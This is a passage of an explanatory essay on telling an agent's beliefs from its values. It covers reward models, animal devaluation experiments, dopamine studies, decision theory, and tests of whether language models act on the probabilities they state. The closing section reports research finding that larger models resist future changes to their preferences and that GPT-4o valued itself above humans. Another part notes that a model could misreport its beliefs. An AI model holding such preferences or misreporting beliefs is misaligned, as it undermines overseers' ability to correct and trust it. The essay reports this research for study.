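Marom also advises defining attributes as observable events, such as "the user opens the app at least three times in the next week" instead of "the user is happy with the product". This should make the estimate more definite, but it turns the attribute into a proxy. For example, users may open an app repeatedly because they can't get it to work.

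### Overlapping, unreliable and missing attributes

Two attributes can be correlated without overlapping. A robot that hurries may deliver more packages and break more things, but its owner still cares about both deliveries and breakages for their own sake. Analysts can use correlations to find objectives that might overlap, then ask whether the person would still care about one if the other stayed fixed. Developers can test a reward model similarly, using pairs of answers that differ in only one respect. If a politer version of the same answer also gets a higher score for accuracy, the model isn't scoring politeness and accuracy separately.

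In LEMUR, each teacher's reward model has a separate output for each hidden component, such as speed and saving energy. But a comparison shows only which clip has the higher weighted total. The separate outputs can therefore be wrong even when the total is right, as with the successor features that Touati and colleagues trained only on the total.

Adikari and colleagues partly address this by varying the weights slightly between comparisons and giving the reward model the weights the teacher used. This separates the components only for weights close to the teacher's own. The method also suits programmed teachers better than human ones, who can't easily judge a clip by weights of exactly 0.57 and 0.43. A simpler version with one score per teacher and no stated weights worked almost as well.

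Scores learned in one context can also fail in another. Adikari and colleagues compared LEMUR with several methods, one of which learned its rewards from expert demonstrations and then kept them fixed. On the hopping task, that method's results peaked midway through training and then declined, probably because the agent had started to behave in ways the demonstrations didn't cover. LEMUR keeps collecting comparisons during training, much as an analyst should ask for the weights again when the options change.

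None of these checks will reveal an attribute that nobody thought of. Marom warns that leaving out something important makes the model optimise a proxy for the real goal. One way to find a missing attribute is to compare the evaluator's ranking with the person's reaction to whole options. Although R scores highest, the robot's owner might hesitate over it and then realise that the trolley rattles.

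## Evidence from animals and the brain

Experimenters can test whether a rat predicts outcomes by changing how much it wants a food, then seeing whether it acts on the change before it can learn by trial and error. A rat that predicts which food it will get should adjust at once, while a rat that stores only a value for each action should carry on as before, like the robot that stored the number 4.

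### The devaluation test

The standard test has three stages. A rat first learns to press a lever for sucrose. The experimenter then makes the sucrose unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by giving it some sucrose and then an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill. Finally, the rat can press the lever again, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

The experimenter withholds the sucrose because a rat that doesn't predict the outcome could otherwise learn to press less by tasting pellets it now dislikes. A control group goes through the same stages with sucrose that is still attractive. If the first group presses less than the controls, its pressing must depend on a prediction of sucrose and on sucrose's current value. Psychologists call the pressing goal-directed in that case, and a habit if the two groups press equally.

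Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, reviews experiments that Christopher Adams published in 1982. Rats that had earned 100 sucrose rewards pressed the lever less after the sucrose was devalued, while rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as their controls. When Adams later delivered sucrose again, both groups pressed less than their controls. The heavily trained rats had therefore learned to dislike sucrose, but this didn't reduce their pressing until they tasted it again.

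Adams then varied the training to find out what produces a habit:

| Training | Presses | Rewards | Pressed less after devaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward for every press | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| A reward for every press | 500 | 500 | No |
| Mostly one reward per nine presses, over 2 days | About 500 | 100 | Yes |
| The same, over 10 days | About 500 | 100 | No |
| Mostly one reward per ten presses, after nine sessions of free sucrose | About 550 | 100, plus the free sucrose | No |

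The third row shows that 500 presses aren't enough to create a habit. Spreading the sessions out and getting the rat used to the reward both seem to matter.

Sensitivity to devaluation also depends on the rule for earning rewards. In 1983 Adams, Anthony Dickinson and a colleague compared ratio schedules, where rats earn a reward after a certain number of presses, with interval schedules, where a press earns a reward only after a certain time has passed. After just two sessions of 30 rewards each, only the rats on ratio schedules were sensitive to devaluation. Pressing faster earns more sucrose on a ratio schedule but makes little difference on an interval schedule, so a rat on an interval schedule has less evidence that its pressing causes the reward.

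Habits also fail to adjust when an action's results change but the value of those results stays the same. In a 1998 experiment, Dickinson and colleagues trained rats on two levers, then arranged for presses on one of them to delay a sugar solution. Rats that had earned 120 rewards on each lever pressed the delaying lever less, while rats that had earned 360 on each kept pressing both.

### How general the effect of long training is

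Several experiments found no such effect. In 1985 Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained the same rats moderately on one response and extensively on another, and devaluation reduced both equally. In 1988 they found greater sensitivity to devaluation after long training. Their rats had several responses and rewards to track, which may have kept the connection between each action and its result noticeable.

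Nelson's own experiments fit this explanation. Rats formed habits as their rate of pressing became steady, but heavily trained rats were sensitive to devaluation if Nelson had changed the schedule or the size of the reward. Nelson suggests that habits develop once the overall relationship between pressing and reward is well predicted. An agent designed this way would put effort into predicting outcomes only while it still predicted them poorly.

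Recent work has extended the test to mice with their heads held still, which makes it easier to record from their brains. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice pressed a lever for one flavour of a nutrition drink. Before each test, they had 45 minutes to drink either that flavour or another. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking the other. They had drunk similar amounts of both, so general fullness can't explain the difference.

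Long training probably doesn't erase the prediction of the outcome. *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003) compared damage to two neighbouring regions at the front of the brain. Rats with damage to the prelimbic region were insensitive to devaluation after either short or long training, while those with damage to the infralimbic region stayed sensitive even after long training. The infralimbic region therefore seems to help habits override predictions that the rat still has.

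Dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward, affects this shift. Nelson gave rats amphetamine, which raises dopamine levels, before training and found that they formed habits unusually early. Blocking D1 dopamine receptors reversed the effect, while blocking D2 receptors strengthened it.

A rat that ignores devaluation might still be predicting an outcome, but in too little detail. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, suggest that long training can blur a prediction of fresh watermelon into a prediction of something juicy and pleasant. If watermelon then makes the animal ill, it may still find the vaguer prediction attractive. On this account, the evaluator has the right values, but the prediction lacks the detail needed to apply them. The standard devaluation test can't distinguish this from a stored value. Dayan and Berridge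 propose testing which other rewards a cue makes the animal work harder for. A blurred prediction of food should increase effort for other foods but not for drugs or sex, while a pure value should increase effort for all of them.

### A cue for salt

Whereas devaluation makes a good outcome worse, Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational ‘‘Wanting’’*, made a disgusting outcome attractive by using a bodily need their rats had never experienced. They fitted 12 rats with tubes that squirted liquid into their mouths. When one lever came out of the wall, with a distinctive sound, the rat received a salt solution about three times as strong as seawater. Another lever was followed by a squirt of sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing. The liquid came whether or not the rats pressed the levers.

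After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic severe salt deficiency, and the next day presented the levers without any liquid.

The rats approached, sniffed, grasped and nibbled the salt lever the first time it appeared after the injections. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change, so the injections hadn't simply made them more active or more attracted to levers in general.

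The rats tasted the salt again only afterwards. They now licked their lips and paws about 40 times as often as before, as they would for something pleasant. That night they drank 20.7 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with 2.7 ml normally. Once their salt levels had recovered, they were much less attracted to the lever, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

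A single stored value can't explain this result, because the rats had learned that value only from unpleasant experiences. Temporal-difference learning would have needed at least one pleasant taste of salt to begin correcting it. The rats must have learned that the lever predicted salt, and something in their bodies must have changed how much they valued salt.

However, the result may not apply to every kind of behaviour. Robinson and Berridge note that in some earlier experiments, rats newly deprived of salt didn't work for it until they had tasted it in that state. In others, rats pressed more on a lever that had delivered salt, or returned to the place where they had found it. Robinson and Berridge think it matters whether the setting includes a distinctive cue that can itself become attractive. A rat may therefore revalue a lever it sees but not a plan it has to recall.

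Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons, in a separate group of rats. The salt lever and the salt deficiency together raised Fos by about 1,700% in part of the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine, and by more than 450% in the ventral tegmental area, which sends dopamine there. The deficiency alone had smaller effects. They also list the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, among the activated regions, but the increase there wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.11).

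High activity in a brain region doesn't show that the region is needed for a behavior. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that dopamine neurons respond differently to the taste of salt depending on the animal's salt balance. Yet blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on salt appetite. The blocking experiment tested the appetite for salt itself, so dopamine in the nucleus accumbens might still be needed for a lever to become attractive.

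### Four ways to revalue the lever

Dayan and Berridge argue that the rats used a model, in the sense that the lever made them predict saltiness as well as a value. The model could be very simple. In Pavlov's idea of stimulus substitution, a cue activates some of the same sensory brain areas as the outcome it predicts. The body's response to saltiness then determines whether the cue is attractive, without any search through possible futures.

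A more elaborate planner wouldn't necessarily do better, because it might predict "strong salt" and then retrieve its value from memory, which is disgust. To pass the test, an agent needs an evaluator that can calculate a value for an outcome the agent has never enjoyed.

Dayan and Berridge also cite a different kind of evidence that animals predict which reward they will get. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food usually learns little about a tone later added to the light, because the food is no longer surprising. But if the experimenter switches to a different food of equal value when adding the tone, the animal does learn about the tone, which it would not do if it predicted only value.

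*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes how the body's state could change the motivational value of a cue:

V = (r + log κ) + γV(next state)

Here r is the value the animal learned for the cue, and κ represents the current state of its brain and body. In the training state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. If r is −2 and salt deficiency raises κ to 55, the first term becomes about +2. But a κ that applied to every cue would also have made the sugar lever and the third lever more attractive. It has to apply only to cues for salt, so the brain still needs to track which cues predict salt.

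A successor representation would also work. It would record that the salt lever leads to the state "salt in the mouth", and the rat would multiply this prediction by the state's new reward. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, object that this takes a lot of memory and that researchers usually locate it in the cortex, which fruit flies lack even though they too adjust their behaviour to their needs.

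Another explanation is that animals treat hunger, thirst and salt deficiency as part of the state, and learn a value for every combination of place and need. This cannot explain the result of the salt test, because the rats had never been salt-deficient before and so would have had no stored value for any combination that included salt deficiency. The fourth explanation, which Millidge and colleagues favour, is that animals store a separate value for each kind of reward.

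### The Reward Bases model

The model splits the reward in a state x into components such as food, water and salt:

r(x) = Σ mᵢrᵢ(x)

Each rᵢ measures one kind of reward, and the weight mᵢ is how much the animal currently needs it. The animal learns a value Vᵢ for each component by ordinary temporal-difference learning, with its own prediction error:

δᵢ = rᵢ(x) + γVᵢ(x′) − Vᵢ(x)

Vᵢ(x) ← Vᵢ(x) + αδᵢ

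When it has to act, it adds up the components using its needs at that moment:

V(x) = Σ mᵢVᵢ(x)

Suppose the salt lever leads to one unit of salt on the next step. With γ = 0.9, the lever's salt value settles at 0.9. If the animal has more salt than it needs and m is −1, the lever is worth −0.9. If the animal then becomes deficient and m rises to 1, the lever is immediately worth 0.9. The sugar lever has a salt value of 0, so its worth doesn't change.

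The weight could depend on the difference between the body's ideal and current salt levels. The brain could then have an inborn rule for valuing salt and apply it correctly the first time the animal ran short of salt.

This explanation works only if the salt component measures the amount of salt. If it recorded how pleasant the salt had tasted, the lever's value would be an outdated forecast of disgust, like the customer's rating of the delivery robot. Millidge and colleagues assume that rats are born with a salt component. Their model in effect stores long-run predictions of a few outcomes that matter for survival, and they describe it as a compressed successor representation.

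The model therefore has similar limits to successor features. The animal can instantly calculate the optimal values for new weights only if its best policy stays the same, although Millidge and colleagues write that it can do so for any new weights. The salt experiment doesn't test this limit, because the salt arrived whatever the rats did. The model also needs a component for every distinction the animal may come to care about. For example, a rat poisoned by one food has to lower the value of that food alone, but lowering a single weight on "food" would lower the value of all foods.

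Needs may also interact, as when a very thirsty animal finds dry food unrewarding. Millidge and colleagues note that some earlier models, which treat reward as progress towards an ideal state of the body, can explain why one need makes other rewards less valuable. But those models learn only one overall value, so they can't explain instant revaluation.

### What the simulations show

Millidge and colleagues first put a simulated agent in a grid of 36 squares with three objects, only one of which was valuable at a time. When the valuable object changed, the Reward Bases agent adapted about as well as one with a successor representation. Both did better than an agent with a single value per square, though both still needed some retraining after each change. The Reward Bases agent stored 36 × 3 = 108 numbers, while the successor representation needed 36 × 36 = 1,296.

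The model also reproduced the salt experiment, while an ordinary temporal-difference learner kept avoiding the lever. This shows the explanation is possible, but the test isn't demanding, because the researchers built in the salt component and scaled the results to match the rats' behaviour.

Another simulation modeled an experiment in which rats learned to press one lever for food and another for sucrose. Experimenters let the rats eat their fill of one reward and then measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. On the first trial, before the rats had received the unwanted reward from its lever, that lever already produced less dopamine than the other. Reward Bases can explain this difference, which a model with one stored value can't, although Millidge and colleagues chose the weights to fit the data.

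To match these measurements, they multiplied each prediction error by the current need, m, which makes learning proportional to m². An animal then learns a quarter as fast when m is 0.5 as when it is 1, and not at all when m is 0. This fits evidence that animals learn less about food when they are full. The rats in the salt experiment can also learn in this version, because m² is positive even when m is negative. But Dayan and Berridge cite experiments in which animals learned about salt when it had no particular value to them, and later used what they had learned. If m was 0 in those experiments, this version can't explain them.

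### Nineteen neurons from one monkey

In the standard theory, dopamine neurons all signal the same prediction error. If animals store separate values, different neurons might signal different errors. Millidge and colleagues looked for such differences in the only suitable recordings they knew of, which Armin Lak and colleagues had published.

A monkey saw one of five pictures, each of which predicted a particular amount of juice or banana. Its earlier choices between the pictures showed that it valued the largest portions of juice and banana most. If every neuron carried the same error, those that responded strongly to the large-juice picture should also have responded strongly to the large-banana picture. Across the 19 neurons, the correlation between the two responses was close to zero. Millidge and colleagues then shuffled the juice and banana trials together 1,000 times, and the correlation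 was higher in every shuffle than in the real data.

They also fitted each neuron's number of spikes (electrical pulses) with the equation

spikes = b₀ + b₁ × value + b₂ × value × type

where type is 1 for juice and −1 for banana. For example, a neuron with b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 1 fires 5 more spikes for each extra unit of value in juice, but only 3 more for each unit in banana. All 19 neurons had a positive b₁, so they all fired more for more valuable rewards when the effects of juice and banana are averaged. In seven of them b₂ was also statistically significant, when about one would be expected by chance.

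Most neurons responded to a mixture of the two rewards, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the model, where each neuron responds to only one kind. Millidge and colleagues therefore simulated a network in which each dopamine neuron carried a random mixture of the errors. The network still learned the correct separate values for the five pictures.

Recordings of nineteen neurons from one monkey can show that some of its dopamine neurons distinguish juice from banana, but not how common this is or which other rewards the neurons might distinguish. The recordings also don't test the model's most important assumption, that the brain multiplies stored values by current needs, because the monkey wanted both rewards throughout and the experimenters didn't change its hunger or thirst. Millidge and colleagues say that this weighting isn't needed to explain the recordings.

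Other evidence makes the selectivity more plausible. When researchers put food or water directly into animals' stomachs, different dopamine neurons responded to each, and the two responses were again uncorrelated. In fruit flies, separate dopamine neurons respond to sugar, water, courtship and unpleasant events, and mostly connect to separate compartments of the brain. The fly data fit the simplest version of Reward Bases better than the monkey data do. But dopamine neurons also respond to movement and to the sensory features of rewards, so a neuron that responds more strongly to juice may not be calculating a separate value for it.

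### Models that train stored values

An animal can both predict outcomes and store values. Dayan and Berridge describe how a model that predicts outcomes could train the stored values, either while the animal rests or sleeps, or by supplying prediction errors while it acts. Soltani and Koechlin (2021), in *Computational models of adaptive behavior and prefrontal cortex*, similarly suggest that an animal anticipating an outcome covertly experiences what that outcome is now worth, which can gradually change its stored values.

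A delivery robot could do the same. After its owner doubled the weight on damage, it could use the pair (9, 5) to correct its stored value of 4 overnight, then act quickly the next day without predicting anything. Such updating would also complicate the devaluation test. If a rat's model had already updated its stored values between the illness and the test, the rat would press less even if only those values controlled its pressing.

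### Whether the brain has a common currency

A monkey could choose between juice and banana by comparing them on a common currency, a single scale on which the brain measures the value of everything. The responses of the 19 dopamine neurons only partly support this idea. One neuron's responses to the five pictures followed the monkey's own order of preference, regardless of the type of reward. Another neuron's response varied strongly with the amount of juice but was about equal for large and small portions of banana. It fired less than usual for the picture of the large banana, even though that was one of the monkey's two favourites.

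In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between different amounts of two juices. Some neurons tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, some tracked the value of the juice the monkey chose, and others tracked which juice it chose. The region therefore seems to represent both the identity of an outcome and its value.

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may not, by default, represent value on a common scale or use such a scale to choose. Economists infer values from choices, and any sufficiently consistent set of choices can be described as if the chooser were maximising a number. A monkey that followed the rule "take the banana unless there is a lot of juice" would appear to have an exchange rate between the two, even if its brain never calculated one. A neuron that fires more for better options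 might reflect attention, or how vigorously the animal is about to move. Hayden and Niv suggest that animals often learn what to do without first working out what each option is worth.

Soltani and Koechlin describe a mechanism of this kind, in which rewards strengthen the link between a stimulus and an action. But the link doesn't include which reward follows, so it can't explain the salt experiment. Explaining that result requires a prediction of salt and a response to it that depends on the body's needs. It doesn't require a common scale, because the rats never had to weigh salt against sugar.

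The neural evidence is also hard to interpret because value and brain activity both drift slowly over a session, so they can be correlated even if they are unrelated. Millidge and colleagues mention a study that questioned, for this reason, earlier reports of value signals in the striatum, part of the basal ganglia. Later work corrected for the problem and still found the signals.

Risky choices raise another difficulty for a common currency based on expected value. To calculate expected value, an animal has to multiply a reward's size by its probability. Soltani and Koechlin report several studies in which monkeys and people seemed to add weighted versions of the two instead. For example, an 80% chance of 2 drops of juice has an expected value of 1.6 drops, and a 40% chance of 5 drops has an expected value of 2. An animal that gives 1 point for each drop and 1 point for each 10 percentage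 points of probability scores them 10 and 9, so it picks the first, even though its expected value is lower.

The animal could reach the same decision by comparing the options one attribute at a time, without calculating a total for either. The first option is ahead by 4 points on probability and behind by 3 on size, so it wins by 1. Adding up these differences always gives the same answer as comparing totals, so choices alone can't show whether the animal ever calculated a total.

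## Telling an agent's beliefs from its values by its choices

A designer who builds an agent with an outcome predictor and an evaluator can inspect each part. People and language models aren't built that way, so an observer has to infer their beliefs and values from their behavior. Savage's theorem describes an agent's preferences with one probability function and one utility function, but other pairs of functions describe them equally well. The observer needs an assumption about value to choose between these pairs.

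### How Savage reads beliefs off bets

In Savage's method, an observer first offers someone the same prize on different events. If the person would rather bet on their train being late than on rain, they presumably think a late train is more likely. Comparisons with coin tosses let the observer estimate the probabilities. Someone who would rather bet on rain than on two heads in a row, but would rather bet on heads on a single toss than on rain, gives rain a probability between 1/4 and 1/2. Longer runs of tosses narrow the range. Once the observer has the probabilities, they can work out the person's utilities from preferences between gambles, as in Ramsey's method.

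The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* lists two axioms that this method needs. One, state neutrality, requires the person to rank outcomes in the same order in every state of the world. The other requires that changing the prize doesn't change which event the person would rather bet on. These axioms are not quite enough, so the observer also has to assume that a prize is worth the same amount in every state.

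### The rain example

Suppose someone is indifferent between getting a taxi voucher if it rains tomorrow and getting the same voucher if it stays dry. By Savage's method, they think rain has a probability of 1/2. But a taxi is more useful in the rain. They would also be indifferent if they thought rain had a probability of only 1/3 and valued the voucher twice as much on a wet day, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1.

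More bets of this kind don't help. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, shows that an observer can replace the probabilities with any others, as long as none is zero, and adjust the utilities in each state to compensate:

new utility = old utility × (old probability / new probability)

Suppose the voucher is worth 1 in both states. If the probability of rain falls from 1/2 to 1/3, the voucher must be worth 1.5 in the rain and 0.75 in dry weather to keep probability times utility the same in each state. Rescaling all utilities this way leaves every act's expected utility unchanged.

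The delivery robot may avoid the stairs because it expects damage 30% of the time and gives damage a weight of −2, or because it expects damage 60% of the time and gives it a weight of −1. An owner who wanted it to use the stairs couldn't tell from this choice whether to correct its forecast or its weight on damage.

Tsakas gives an example with higher stakes. A woman's husband is paralysed but may recover. She is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her when he is well enough to enjoy it, the same indifference means she thinks his chance is about 82%.

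Savage's axioms rule out some cases like this. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2017) imagines a man betting on his wife's operation, which he thinks she has an even chance of surviving. If her death would make him more cautious about money, he might prefer a bet on some 10% event in which she survives to a bet on her death when $100 is at stake, but reverse this preference when $9 is at stake. That breaks the axiom that changing the prize shouldn't change which event he prefers to bet on. But if her death would make every dollar worth half as much to him, his bets satisfy all the axioms, and Savage's method assigns a probability of 2/3 to her survival.

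Savage answered by describing outcomes more fully. "A voucher" becomes "a voucher on a wet day" or "a voucher on a dry day", and each can have a fixed utility. However, Savage's theorem needs preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, and these now include impossible ones, such as getting "a voucher on a wet day" when the day is dry. In a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, which Tsakas quotes, Savage called the problem serious but added, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

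An observer who only wants to predict someone's bets doesn't need to separate that person's beliefs and values, because the products of probability and utility are enough. But the separation matters to someone who wants an expert's opinion on the weather, or who wants to change a person's behaviour and has to decide whether to inform them or appeal to their values.

### Jeffrey and Bolker's theory

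Richard Jeffrey's decision theory avoids the impossible bets. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, explain that it treats acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, to which an agent assigns both a probability and a desirability. "I have a voucher and it rains" is one such proposition, so the value of a voucher can depend on the weather. The desirability of a proposition p is an average over the different ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if p is true:

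Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

In the 1960s the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that preferences satisfying certain conditions fit this formula. But the theorem leaves the probabilities less settled than Savage's does. Suppose one pair of functions fits, with the zero of desirability set so that the average over all possibilities is 0. For a small number c, this pair fits just as well:

P′(p) = P(p) × [1 + c × Des(p)]

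Des′(p) = Des(p) / [1 + c × Des(p)]

For example, rain might have a probability of 0.6 and a desirability of −4, and dry weather a probability of 0.4 and a desirability of 6. With c = 0.1, the probabilities become 0.36 for rain and 0.64 for dry weather, and the desirabilities become about −6.7 and 3.75. Every preference stays the same, but rain is more likely than dry weather in the first description and less likely in the second.

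The quantity in brackets must always be positive, so c can't be 0.1 if any possibility has a desirability of −10 or less. If desirability has no upper or lower limit, c must be 0, which makes the probabilities unique.

Many economists dislike this result because they want to infer beliefs from preferences alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher James Joyce thinks Jeffrey's theory is right about this, because reasonable conditions on preferences shouldn't be enough to determine what someone believes. Joyce suggests adding separate conditions on which propositions the agent considers more likely. Richard Bradley instead gets a unique probability function by including preferences about conditionals, such as "if it rains, the match is off".

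### Evidence that can break the tie

The most obvious extra evidence is what the person says. If they sincerely say that rain has a probability of 1/3 and act on that belief, their bets show that they value the voucher twice as much in the rain. Economists prefer bets partly because people don't always act on what they say.

An observer can also ask the person to imagine that rain has some known probability. If they would be indifferent between the two vouchers when that probability is 1/3, they value the voucher twice as much when it rains as when it doesn't, and the observer can use this to work out their real belief from their real bets. Edi Karni and David Schmeidler turned this idea into a theorem. But nobody can choose on the basis of beliefs they don't have, so the observer still has to rely on what the person says they would choose. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must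 similarly use evidence beyond choices.

New information alone doesn't show whether beliefs or values explain a choice. Suppose a forecast of rain is four times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. After hearing it, someone who gave rain a probability of 1/2 moves to 4/5, and someone who gave it 1/3 moves to 2/3. The second person values the voucher twice as much in the rain, so for both people the bet on rain is now worth four times as much as the bet on dry weather.

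They do differ in how often they expect to hear that forecast, and Tsakas proposes a method that can use this difference. The observer first tells the person that the forecaster predicts rain on 40% of days. The observer then offers bets on what the forecast was, some of which pay only if it rains and others only if it stays dry. On a wet day the voucher is worth the same whatever the forecaster predicted, so these bets reveal beliefs without interference from values. If they show that the person expects a forecast of rain before 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones, the person's probability of rain must be 1/3, because

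1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.4

In Tsakas's example, the woman learns that her husband had a 50% chance of receiving an experimental drug instead of a placebo, and she bets on which one he got. The method still has to assume that once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which pill he took. That is probably true, and it is easier to defend than assuming she doesn't care whether he recovers.

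Other methods rely on the agent's ability to influence events. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (Karni, 2008) models agents who plan an action and a bet for each piece of information they might receive. Their actions can change the probabilities of events, and they revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Their preferences among these plans determine a unique set of starting beliefs.

### Whether language models act on the chances they state

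Researchers can ask a language model for a probability, then ask for a decision in a fresh conversation that doesn't include its earlier answer. They can also repeat both questions as often as they like. This makes it easier to check whether stated beliefs account for choices in a language model than in a person.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families contracts to write Python code. A correct program earned $1 and a failure cost $1. Each model saw nine contracts in a row, and the researchers ran 512 such series. They chose the tasks so that the models could do half of them, which meant accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and decided whether to accept.

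A model that maximises expected utility should accept whenever its chance of success is above some threshold, which may depend on its earnings so far. Nearly all the decisions fit this pattern. The threshold p also reveals the model's utility for money, u, because at that point accepting and declining are equally good:

p × u(earnings + 1) + (1 − p) × u(earnings − 1) = u(earnings)

For example, if u(0) = 0, u(1) = 1, and the threshold is 0.7 when the model has earned nothing, then u(−1) is about −2.3, so losing a dollar counts more than twice as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense. They were also overconfident, and their average stated chance of success stayed above 50% even after many failures.

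Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the contracts, which raised its profits, although its stated chances of success fell only slightly. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. But a model whose actual estimates fell while its stated estimates stayed high would make the same choices. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that stated confidence may not guide decisions, but they think the close fit between the two suggests that it does.

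That fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models gave the chance and the decision in the same reply and could have made the two match. The models were also instructed to decline any contract they weren't confident about, which encourages a high threshold.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (February 2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues asked models for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. They used four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. They tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, five times each. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

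If a stated probability reflects all the model's information about a patient's condition, the model's decision shouldn't help predict that condition any further. Suppose the model gives every patient in two groups a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it only in the first group. If heart disease is more common in the first group, the model used information that its stated probability left out.

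All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though often by a small margin. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the average error in predicting a patient's condition by about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15% for Llama. Rounding might explain some of this, since a model that rounds both 27% and 33% to "30%" can still make decisions based on the difference.

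A second test checked whether decisions moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly didn't in one, Llama on fever. In the other six, the results were consistent with decisions that sometimes stayed the same but never moved the wrong way.

These tests allow the model to have any utilities that depend only on its decision and on whether the patient has the condition. Without some such restriction, any behaviour would fit the stated beliefs, because the model could simply value diagnosing one patient and deferring on another. Passing both tests would show only that the model behaved like some agent with those beliefs. Yamin and colleagues note that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

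### Inferring values from medical choices

A second paper, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, May 2026), used the same tasks and models to infer values. It treats a model's stated probability as its belief and estimates how bad a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral would have to be to best explain the model's decisions. Suppose a model that isn't allowed to defer switches to diagnosing illness when its stated probability passes 20%. This implies that it treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. But if the model really acts on a probability of 1/3 when its stated probability is 20%, the ratio is only two, the same problem as in the taxi voucher example.

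The researchers checked how often the models made the best decision under these costs. They also asked the models to report their own costs, and ran a version in which the prompt included the patient's true probability of illness, estimated from the data. The table gives the percentage of decisions that were best.

| Model | Costs inferred from choices | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred after giving the true probability |
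|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 98.8% |

The models described their own costs poorly, although the inferred costs had an advantage because the researchers had fitted them to the choices. Some of the consistency is also less impressive than it looks, because in some settings a model deferred almost every time. A very low cost of deferral fits that behaviour whatever the model believes about each patient.

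Telling a model which costs to use usually moved the costs inferred from its choices in the right direction. Some moved only part of the way, others overshot, and a minority moved the wrong way. The researchers predicted how much each of these prompts should improve decisions if the model adopted the requested costs and kept its beliefs. Their predictions correlated with the actual improvements at 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they instead used the costs inferred after the prompt, but they had inferred those costs from the same decisions whose improvement they were predicting.

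Supplying true probabilities had a less predictable effect. In an agent with a separate predictor and evaluator, better forecasts would leave the weights unchanged. When Yamin and colleagues assumed this, their predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements. When they let the weights change too, the correlation was 0.75. The models acted as if deferring had become less desirable, and the researchers conclude that the probabilities also changed the models' effective preferences.

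Another possible explanation is that the models weren't acting on the probabilities they first stated. In that case, the first set of inferred costs was wrong, and what looks like a change in values may partly be a change in beliefs. Consistent with this, the inferred costs also changed when the researchers gave the models back their own stated probabilities, which should have made no difference to an agent already acting on them. Adding random noise to the stated probabilities barely affected the inferred costs, but that doesn't rule out a consistent bias.

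### Utility Engineering

In *Utility Engineering* (February 2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues studied the preferences of 23 language models across a much wider range of outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and made the models choose between two at a time. They asked each question in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

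They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with some random variation to allow for inconsistent answers. If two outcomes have average utilities 1 apart and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the one with the higher average about 84% of the time. These utilities described the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples, while random preferences would produce such a cycle 25% of the time.

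Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Some of the inferred values were disturbing. GPT-4o appeared to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also tended to give lower ratings to futures in which their preferences had reversed, much as the delivery robot had a reason to prevent its owner from changing its weights.

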